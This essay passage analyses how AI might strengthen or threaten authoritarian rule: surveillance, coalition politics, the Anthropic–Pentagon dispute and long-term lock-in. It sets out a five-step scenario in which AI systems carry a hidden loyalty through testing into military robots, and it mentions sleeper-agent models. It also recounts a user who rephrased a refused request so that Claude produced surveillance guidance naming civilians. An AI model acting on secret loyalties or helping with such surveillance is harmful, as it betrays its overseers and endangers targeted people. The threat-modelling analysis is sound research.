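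Weeks after the government punished officials for abusing the health code system, some depositors' codes turned red again (Feng 2022, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*). Depositors still gathered on 10 July outside a central bank branch in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, where security officials clashed with them and broke up the protest. The next day the province promised to start repaying customers (Central Banking, *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*).

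Officials knew whom they wanted to keep away and deliberately turned these depositors' codes red. The depositors were therefore not false positives, and the case is little evidence of whether AI can find unknown opponents. It does show how easily officials can use a public-health system against people they have already identified. It also shows that people who were angry enough could still win concessions from the government, even after losing a street fight.

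### The blank-paper protests

In October 2022, banners denouncing the "dictator" and the surveillance state appeared on a Beijing bridge. In late November, people in many cities protested against the lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words that could be censored. Patricia Thornton, who studies Chinese politics, describes the movement as a mixture of workers impoverished by lockdowns, tired middle-class residents and students, and young Chinese people abroad who helped through social media. The authorities looked for "foreign forces" behind the protests, which Thornton thinks shows that the security apparatus could not recognise unorganised anger.

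On 7 December, Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens it and tries to repair the damage. They argue that rigid automated controls had built up the anger behind the street protests.

Other accounts give the protests a smaller part:

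- Pei puts the Omicron variant and the economic cost first. Restrictions were no longer containing the virus, manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row, and health spending had risen by nearly 18 per cent over the year. The leadership had begun to relax the policy on 10 November, more than two weeks before the protests. He thinks they turned a gradual exit into a sudden one, although the party could have crushed them quickly.
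- Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post, in *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, that the protests were a major political factor in speeding up the change.
- Zhuoran Li argues that local officials read vague instructions from Beijing as permission to reopen, and that the centre then had to accept it. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* summarises his view alongside that of the political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, who thinks Omicron produced so many cases that the system collapsed under its own weight.
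- Anne Stevenson-Yang, also in ChinaSource's summary, suspects a quiet revolt within the leadership but admits that she has no proof.

Pei's account fits the sequence of events best. The protests probably hastened a change that the virus had already made hard to avoid. They also fit the calibration dilemma awkwardly, since the government loosened its controls on infection rather than its search for opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves note that the authorities detained or pressured some protesters while the health restrictions were ending.

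The episode better supports the narrower claim that coercing large numbers of harmless people can create opponents. A surveillance system that wrongly flags many people may therefore raise the proportion of opponents in the population.

### What fear hides from the ruler

Surveillance also affects what people are willing to reveal. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people pretend in public to support what they privately oppose. A man who hates the government may applaud its speeches because his colleagues are watching. His colleagues may be doing the same, and each takes the others' applause as a reason to keep quiet.

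Revolts are hard to foresee because people's willingness to protest can depend on how many others are protesting. Imagine ten employees who all privately oppose the government. Two of them would each protest if one other person did, a third would join two protesters, a fourth would join three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody will go first, so nobody protests. If one of the first two then becomes angry enough to protest alone, the other joins, then the third, and eventually all ten are protesting, even though the private opinions of the other nine have not changed.

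Fear protects a ruler, but it also keeps people from telling him what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that this is why authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems. They want to learn people's views without letting people find out what everybody else thinks.

Censorship can also deprive a government of information. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, point out that a government that silences independent sources may come to depend on regional officials or its security services for information, and they can exploit that dependence to pursue their own aims. Chinese censors have dealt with this problem by leaving much criticism online and removing posts that might lead to collective action.

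Fear has similar effects inside the state. Pei writes that Chinese officials hardly dared to prepare for the end of the Covid restrictions, because even stocking up on fever medicine could have looked like disloyalty.

A government can also benefit when people believe it is always watching. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any prisoner at any moment. The prisoners would behave because they could never tell when he was looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments use AI's reputation in the same way, which they call the "panopticon bluff". People censor much more of what they say than the state can actually monitor.

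A bluff about what surveillance can detect weakens once people see the system fail. Fienberg similarly argued that the polygraph may deter spies and prompt confessions as long as people believe in it, but that its long-run usefulness depends on whether it works. Advertising surveillance also makes people more guarded, so a ruler who tells his subjects that he reads their messages may frighten them, but he will learn less about what they think than if he read the messages secretly.

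### Could AI see through the pretence?

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression damages the data used to train AI. If people avoid sensitive subjects or disguise what they mean, the data contains fewer honest examples of dissent, and the model becomes worse at recognising it. In his experiment on Chinese censorship, AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

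Karpa and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which surveillance produces large amounts of data that companies can use to build better surveillance systems, which then collect more and better data. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article Yang co-wrote, notes that data from democracies is also valuable for AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. A government might train a model on the speech of people who express anger openly, then use it to look for traces of anger in people who do not.

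These arguments are compatible. Yang's experiment concerns censorship, where a model judges what people have chosen to write. Private messages, purchases and journeys are harder to fake day after day, and someone who suddenly starts leaving his phone at home may attract attention by doing so. But people who know that the state reads their private messages will be careful what they write in them too.

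Rulers will probably learn more from AI about who is unhappy than about who will act. Even a perfect reading of the ten employees' minds would have found ten opponents on both the quiet day and the day of the protest. Predicting the protest would have required knowing how each employee would respond to the others, which the employees might not have known themselves. Knowing about discontent also may not be enough, as the police found in Leipzig.

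### From scoring people to investigating them

Anastasopoulos and Lian are mostly thinking of systems that score people. Language models can now also investigate a case by reading someone's posts, tracing their contacts, comparing sources and writing a report. Such a model might find that the dissident's sister calls him mainly about their mother's illness.

Governments have started using AI to look for opponents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, discovered among its users between January and July 2026. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose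 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), other users in China had Claude score posts and articles for political sensitivity and flag people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In one operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the operator fed Claude conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, had it pick out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families, and used it to write to possible informers in the local Arabic dialect.

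AI could make false positives cheaper to investigate. Suppose that each of the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example takes 40 hours to resolve. Resolving them all would take 200 human officers a year, at 2,000 hours each. At the $1 to $5 an hour estimated earlier for late 2026, the same number of hours of AI work would cost between $400,000 and $2 million, if the hardware available at that price could do an investigator's job.

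There is little evidence on whether these investigations are accurate. Anthropic reports how many the Chinese office produced but not how many were correct. It also says that nearly all the operations were aimed at dissident and diaspora communities that these governments had targeted before. Opponents are much more common in such groups than in the general population, so they are easier to find there. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

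Researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, add in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) that Anthropic could see only part of what was happening and was unsure who was behind some operations. Claude sometimes refused to help, but in one case where it declined to write a surveillance report, the user rephrased the request and Claude produced guidance that named ten civilians. Anthropic banned the accounts, but this did not necessarily end the surveillance. Mali's government ended up running its system on its own computers with other models.

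### When mistakes cost the ruler nothing

The calibration dilemma depends on false positives hurting the ruler as well as the innocent people he punishes. Some of the harm to him is wasted police time, which AI investigators may reduce. Most of the rest comes from angry people, who can strike, hide their income, riot or persuade soldiers to stand aside. Henan's government dispersed protesting bank depositors and promised the next day to repay them. A government with obedient robots and an automated economy could have refused.

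Such a government could set its threshold as low as it liked. If it wanted to catch ten plotters and did not mind locking up 10,000 other people, a 99 per cent accurate test would be good enough. Xinjiang may be the nearest existing case. The Chinese government applies AI risk scores to the Uyghurs, who have little power to hurt it, and has treated vast numbers of them as suspects. It still relies on many human police to do so.

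Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that false positives teach people that obedience will not keep them safe. But in the earlier example, an innocent person has a 1 per cent chance of being listed and a plotter a 99 per cent chance, so obedience still greatly improves a person's odds, even though almost everyone on the list is innocent. Only a much less accurate system, or one that people believed to be random, would remove the reason to obey.

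As of late 2026, rulers still need workers, taxpayers and police, so the dilemma still limits them. If automation made those people unnecessary, it would limit rulers much less in how they treat the general public. Missed threats would still be dangerous, because one saboteur with the right access could do great damage. Lowering the threshold for flagging people would not help if the saboteur left no trace.

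The people most likely to have that access are the engineers, commanders and officials whom the ruler still needs. False positives among them would hurt the ruler even if nobody else's anger mattered. Fienberg's hypothetical agency could hardly dismiss 1,600 of its 10,000 employees to remove eight spies.

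## Would rulers still depend on insiders and on those who build the AI?

People close to a ruler have removed far more dictators than crowds have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. He counted 303 who lost it by unconstitutional means:

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
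| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Frantz and colleagues found that protests have since become a more common cause of regime collapse relative to coups, mainly because coups have become rarer. Their figures count only the fall of whole regimes, so they leave out coups that replace a dictator but keep the rest of his regime. The categories also overlap. Egypt's generals pushed Hosni Mubarak out in 2011 while crowds filled the centre of Cairo, and it is hard to say whether insiders or protesters removed him.

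Machines that can disperse a crowd would therefore protect a ruler from popular revolt, the less common danger. Whether they would also protect him from his colleagues depends on how many colleagues he still needs and what those people can do to him.

### Why rulers share power

In Svolik's account, a dictator takes office with allies who could remove him. They expect a share of power, and he is always tempted to take more than they agreed, for example by giving his relatives command of the best troops. His allies can't see everything he does. If they notice in time, they may rebel; otherwise he eventually becomes so strong that no rebellion by them could succeed, as Stalin did. Party committees and regular meetings can make a dictatorship more stable because they let allies monitor him.

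Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues developed a more general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), in which every ruler has to keep the support of a "winning coalition". In a dictatorship this is a small group of insiders, such as generals and party bosses. The ruler picks its members from a larger pool of people who could do the job. Supporters stay loyal partly because a new ruler might not pick them.

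A simplified version of the theory, in which rulers only hand out money, shows how much this matters. Suppose a ruler needs W supporters from a pool of S people. A rival can offer those supporters the state's entire revenue for one year, but afterwards he chooses his coalition afresh, and each of them has only a W/S chance of a place. To keep his supporters, the ruler has to spend at least this share of his revenue on them every year:

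(1 − β) / (1 − βW/S)

As before, β is the weight people give to the next year relative to the present one. If it is 0.9, the results are:

| Supporters the ruler needs | People who could do the job | Share of revenue they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 officers | 50,000 | 11% |
| 50 engineers | 5,000 | 10% |
| 5 engineers | 6 | 40% |
| 5 engineers | 5 | 100% |

How much a ruler must pay the people he needs depends only on the ratio of their number to the number who could replace them. Five engineers whom nobody can replace would cost him far more than 5,000 officers who are easy to replace. Automation would reduce the number of people he needs, but he would pay less only if he could also find substitutes for those who remained.

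In later work, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita predicted that a leader who mainly fears a revolt will widen his coalition, which makes the country more democratic, while a leader who mainly fears a coup will shrink it (Smith 2023). If automated policing removed the fear of revolt, the fear of a coup would remain, and rulers would have a reason to share power with even fewer people.

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual account exaggerates the danger. Officers who seize power inherit the government's enemies, so a severe threat can keep them loyal. In their model, coups happen when the ruler and his officers disagree about how serious the threat is. An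 automated army that worked as intended would not try to seize power for itself, but the people able to command or alter it might.

Digital tools may already help rulers against rivals within their own regimes. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, examined 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that rulers whose regimes spread more disinformation online were more likely to survive in office. They think disinformation helps rulers justify purges and silence rivals or keep them from organising. The finding is a correlation from a period before modern AI. Frantz and colleagues found no reliable effect of digital repression on the survival of regimes, so such tools might help a ruler outlast his rivals without making the regime more durable.

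### Who holds the keys?

An automated state would depend on several kinds of specialist. Data-centre operators could shut the machines down, developers could change how the machines behave, and anyone with the passwords and cryptographic keys that authorise commands could give them orders.

Some of these powers are more dangerous to a ruler than others. He would notice a shutdown at once and could send guards to the building. A change a developer made during training might stay hidden for years. A technician who stole the credentials for a robot army could take control of it in minutes and may not need accomplices, whereas a general plotting a coup has to approach other officers, any of whom might report him.

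Tokson describes an extreme case: one person dominates an area through an automated system "without any human allies or supporters." The same arrangement would let one person take that control from the ruler. Automation leaves fewer people able to betray a ruler, but each of them can do more harm.

A ruler could divide control of the machines among several officials, as armed forces do with some nuclear weapons. Seven officials might each have a 5 per cent chance of turning against him, independently of the others. If any one of them could command the machines alone, there would be a 30 per cent chance that a disloyal official could use them against him. If all seven had to agree, a coup would be nearly impossible, but there would be a 30 per cent chance that somebody could block the ruler's own orders. Requiring any four of the seven to agree would reduce each risk to about one in 5,000.

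But conspirators do not act independently. The seven would know one another, and four who agreed to act together could take everything the ruler had. He would need to keep at least four of them contented or afraid, so he would again depend on an elite coalition, though a very small one.

A ruler could keep the only key himself, but then his army would be useless whenever he was ill and would have no commander when he died. Smith notes that the danger of coups and revolts may grow when people believe a leader's health is failing. A ruler can reassure his supporters by naming an heir, but an heir who will inherit the whole army may not want to wait. An order that lasted for several generations would face this problem at each succession.

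Force can keep some specialists at work. Stalin's government made the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and many other engineers design weapons while they were prisoners. But a guard can't easily tell whether an engineer has left a flaw in the software. The ruler would have to trust other engineers to check the work.

### Systems with a hidden master

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest how a leader might escape this dependence too. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, a leader with systems loyal only to himself would need no human developers. The five engineers in the table could then demand almost nothing, because AI could replace them.

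The difficulty lies in knowing whom the systems really serve. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the term "secret loyalties" for cases where an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a spy. They think the likeliest person to arrange this is the head of a leading AI company, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might do it. It could happen as follows:

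1. A company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems.
3. That generation designs the one after it and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces test the company's systems, find nothing wrong and install them in their robots.
5. The chief executive uses the robots to seize power.

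Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a particular signal sets it off, but these are far from a system that can advance someone's interests in situations nobody planned for. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that the deception developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. That safeguard weakens as AI takes over the colleagues' work.

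Detection could also improve. Auditors can test a model on enormous numbers of inputs, study its internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. They are at a disadvantage if the company has much better AI than they do or withholds the training data on security grounds.

Secret loyalties threaten a ruler at least as much as they threaten the public. A dictator who buys a robot army may be installing the supplier's army in his own capital. Human guards who turn against him may grumble, meet in private or start avoiding his friends, but a machine with a hidden master need not behave any differently until it acts. If he checks it with other AI systems from the same company, they may have the same master. Building everything himself only changes which people he has to trust, because the head of his own AI project could do what the company's chief executive might have done.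 (Machines with goals that nobody intended are a further danger.)

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access, where a few people control AI far stronger than anyone else has. AI development already takes place in a small number of organisations, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. A company's leaders might keep the best systems for themselves and cite security as the reason. They could then use these systems to plan a coup, to design weapons without employees who might expose the plan, or to hack robots that the armed forces already use. Hacking the robots could give them control of a force without persuading anyone in it to change sides.

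The people with access to the strongest AI would be a ruler's most dangerous rivals in the country. He could take control of their project, share power with them or set other projects against them. Dictators have long used this last method with soldiers, keeping a presidential guard to watch the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that democracies buy military AI from several suppliers, and that they ensure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator could use several suppliers without limiting his own control.

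### Before the machines are ready

Even if complete automation would free a ruler from insiders, he first needs people to design, fund and install the systems, and to hand over their own duties. Those people can see at least part of what he is building, and many have good reason to object, since the machines might later replace them.

Svolik's account of power-sharing suggests why insiders might fail to act. In that account, dictators gain power in small steps, and allies who wait for certainty may wait too long. Each stage of automation could look harmless, since a system that processes permits or drives supply lorries has an ordinary use. Insiders are strongest at the beginning, when they have the least evidence against the ruler. By the time his purpose is obvious, the machines may be able to protect him.

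A plan that is likely to succeed if the transition takes a year could be close to hopeless if it takes a decade, because insiders would have more time to stop it. Suppose that in each month there is a 2 per cent chance that insiders will recognise the danger and stop the project. The ruler's chance of finishing is 78 per cent if he needs one year, 30 per cent if he needs five and 9 per cent if he needs ten. The real risk would not be constant, and a failed first attempt might make insiders more alert or teach the ruler to be more careful.

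Several things could make the transition short:

- AI that speeds up AI research, so that the necessary abilities arrive close together
- a war, a pandemic or another emergency in which governments install systems with little scrutiny
- a single project that can develop everything in secret
- existing military robots that a ruler could take over instead of building his own

Other things would prolong a ruler's dependence on insiders and on those who build the AI. Robots need factories, metals, batteries and repair shops, which take longer to put in place than software and are harder to hide. If a legislature has to approve the budget, outsiders have a chance to ask questions. Separate suppliers, courts and intelligence services each see part of the project, and deceiving all of them is harder than deceiving one.

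Workers can also expose a plan they can't stop. Tokson warns that full automation would remove these whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is therefore most likely before automation is complete.

Resignation may become a weaker form of protest during this period. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a popular president installs AI throughout the government and carries on after some officials resign. In an ordinary government, a wave of resignations leaves work undone and forces the leader to find willing successors. If AI can fill the vacant posts immediately, officials who resign on principle spare him from having to dismiss them. Officials who stay and delay his plans may be a greater obstacle.

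### AI that refuses

Developers could try to preserve the power of refusal by building it into AI systems. The most explicit attempt is in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how the company wants them to behave and is used in their training. Anthropic shares the worry that AI could replace the people whose refusal has held back would-be rulers. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

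The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less clear-cut cases, Claude has to judge whether someone's power is legitimate. It should consider whether they are gaining it through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

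Claude's ability to refuse is a limited safeguard. The constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers to the general public, not every specialised version. Under it, Claude may decline to take part but should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it, or resist retraining. A ruler who took over the company could therefore have its staff train the refusal away. Refusal is also unreliable. One user got help with surveillance by rephrasing a request that Claude had turned down.

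Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a different standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law on anyone's orders, and legislators to give such agents legal duties of their own. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their owners and disregard the law. Governments would face especially strict rules, because an official with AI henchmen could commit crimes that human subordinates would have refused to carry out.

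This proposal would spare private companies from having to decide which uses of power are acceptable. It would also obstruct most coups, since a coup is illegal when soldiers have to carry it out. It offers much less protection against a leader who controls the legislature and the courts, because he can change the law before he gives the order. Laws can also be vague or out of date. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that AI systems often know less than people do about recent events, which makes them easier to deceive. A robot that obeys the law might still arrest members of parliament if someone convinced it they were terrorists.

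### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute in the United States tested whether an AI supplier can refuse a government. The dispute was over contract terms rather than a seizure of power, and the government was an elected one whose actions courts could review. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began.

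American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited two military uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense told the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

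The department held that a private company should have no say in how the armed forces use the tools they buy. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported.

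Both sides accepted the law as a limit but disagreed over who should apply it. Under O'Keefe's proposal, an AI agent would itself refuse an unlawful order. Under "all lawful uses", the department would decide what was lawful and the model would follow its users' instructions.

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do business with it.

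Anthropic had less control over Claude than the argument suggested. The District Court found that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could decline to sign, but it had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not directly see how the military used the model. If officers had ignored the terms, the company might never have learned of it.

That inconvenienced the Pentagon for about seven months. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said users of the Maven targeting and intelligence system preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to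 a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Michael told Vincent that, whatever one thought of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because its maker might fall behind. The department now intends to use several. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend something similar, because a second supplier makes it harder for one company to control the armed forces through AI that is secretly loyal to it. But having several suppliers also enlarges the pool from which the Pentagon can choose, in the terms of the earlier table. Each supplier becomes easy to replace and can no longer restrain the government by refusing.

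Engineers at rival companies might have restrained the government by refusing to do the work that Anthropic had turned down. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did object, and signed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court records for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI's model still replaced Claude in Maven. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice for an engineer than leaving a job, and enough of OpenAI's staff evidently kept working for the replacement to go ahead.

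The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic. Hegseth had used two laws, so the company brought two cases. In August the District Court struck down one of the designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the models it supplied. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

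In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges in the majority had called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If the majority's reasoning stands, a government can treat an AI's ability to refuse orders as a defect.

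On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to rehear it. A victory would protect companies from being blacklisted for refusing, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to accept their terms. Lin's order describes the department as free to choose any AI supplier it likes.

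## Would the machines stay loyal and keep working for generations?

A government that can choose among AI suppliers, as the Pentagon can, will probably find machines that obey it today. An order meant to last several generations needs machines that will still obey in seventy years, after engineers have replaced all their parts and the ruler who bought them has died. Governments staffed by people have seldom stayed the same for that long, partly because their officials die and others take their place.

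### Death and succession

*AGI and Lock-in* cites two findings about rulers' deaths that seem to conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Both can be right, because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. Take an invented dictator who will die 30 years after taking office, and who until then faces the same risk of a successful coup or revolt every year:

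| Yearly risk of overthrow | Average rule if he dies after 30 years | Average rule if he never ages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 20 years |
| 0.5% | 28 years | 200 years |

If a ruler has a 5 per cent risk each year of losing power, for example because his generals remove him, ending ageing would give him about four more years in power, close to Sandberg's estimate. If automated enforcement cut that risk to 0.5 per cent, the gain would be more than 170 years. Protection from his generals would also help him much less if he were going to die soon anyway.

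An order can survive succession. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, notes that each change of leader in North Korea brought differences in personality, health and competence. The Kim family has nevertheless ruled since 1948.

AI might solve the problem of succession by speeding up medical research to extend a ruler's life, or by giving power to a system that does not die. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

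Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think copies of a person could end up fighting one another, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy would pursue its own happiness. A Politburo made up entirely of copies of Stalin, for example, might not have lasted long. They think AI systems designed for the purpose would be easier to control than copies of people.

New technology can also change beliefs. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect new technology to matter less once one side dominates, because no invention is likely to favour a powerless group enough for it to win.

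### Preserving the ruler's wishes

Machines can't stay loyal to a dead ruler unless they have a record of what he wanted. Written instructions are a poor record. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask the people who wrote it about a dilemma the text doesn't cover. With AGI, a ruler could discuss his wishes at length with an artificial mind, then store it to answer questions after his death.

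Computers can keep such a mind unchanged by using error correction. The simplest method is to store several copies of every bit (a 0 or a 1), compare them regularly and restore whichever value most of them have. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between checks, the chance that most of them are wrong is about:

3 copies: 3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

5 copies: 10 × (1/1,000)³ = 1 in 100 million

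Each further pair of copies cuts the risk almost 300-fold. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of w steps then takes roughly w × log w steps, which is practical even when w is very large.

This works only if the errors are independent. A fire in a data centre could destroy every copy in the building, so a careful ruler would spread copies around the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. Machines with nuclear power would be harder to wipe out than people, since they wouldn't need harvests or sunlight.

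Formation Research shares their confidence in this part of the argument. But error correction preserves only the stored system. It guarantees that a computer will run its software correctly, though the software can still produce a conclusion its owner would have hated.

### Could the goals drift?

A system's makers have to give it the right goals before anyone can preserve them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this alignment problem is easier for a dominant institution than for a company racing its competitors. Human-level AI would be enough, its goals would only need to roughly match the founders', and the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any rival system. They think this easier version can probably be solved with enough time and investment. A ruler with foreign competitors might not have that time.

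A system that starts out loyal could change as it learns, because its goals may not be separate from its knowledge, just as human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions. As ministries merged, borders moved and parties split, a police system trained to protect "the state" might, after forty years, apply the term to something its founder would not have recognised.

One defence is to test the system thoroughly, save it, and regularly return every working copy to the saved state, so that small changes cannot build up. But a system that is reset every night can't investigate a conspiracy that takes months. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would let some systems keep their memories and have fresher copies supervise them. The supervisors would be exposed to less of whatever might have changed an experienced system's goals, but they would also know less about the case.

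Another defence is to let copies vote. If 11 copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But if one case in 20 contains something that misleads every copy in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many mistakes, and copies of a single model should share more.

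Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend having copies of an AI system vote to correct drift only when the drift is effectively random. To find faults the copies share, they would test whether copies given the same evidence in different orders reached different conclusions. If an argument regularly confused or divided the systems, the institution could keep them from considering it. A very cautious institution could stop all research in philosophy, and even in technology, so that its systems never faced a new question.

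They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, though they cannot rule out every possible source of it. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. A ruler who wants stability for three generations needs far less, but he may not be able to let his society stagnate.

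### A constitution with its own enforcer

MacAskill turns these methods into a plan for a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force for ever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police machines could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building machines that do not, and consult the AGI when the rules are unclear.
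3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. He thinks a single country could set up the same system within its borders, but the system would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could permanently hold its share of power.

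A simulated Madison would need a briefing before he could rule on phone tapping, and whoever wrote it could influence his answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests briefing many copies in different ways, which would make the answer harder to manipulate. But this would not help if the founder never had a view on the question. Suppose a constitution reserves command of the army for the founder's descendants, and sixty years later two cousins both claim it. The AGI could settle the dispute at once, and every robot would accept its ruling. That might prevent a civil war, but the AGI, rather than the founder, would be choosing the commander.

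The founder also has to decide whether anyone may amend the constitution. If nobody can, his mistakes will last as long as the order does and could help destroy it. If someone can, ambitious people will compete for that power, which brings back the problem of who controls the machines.

AI companies expect to revise the rules they write for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its version for the next three months at most, while Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. The paper argues that choices made for current models will still strongly influence later, more powerful ones. This would help a ruler who wanted continuity, but later models might also inherit faults.

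### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

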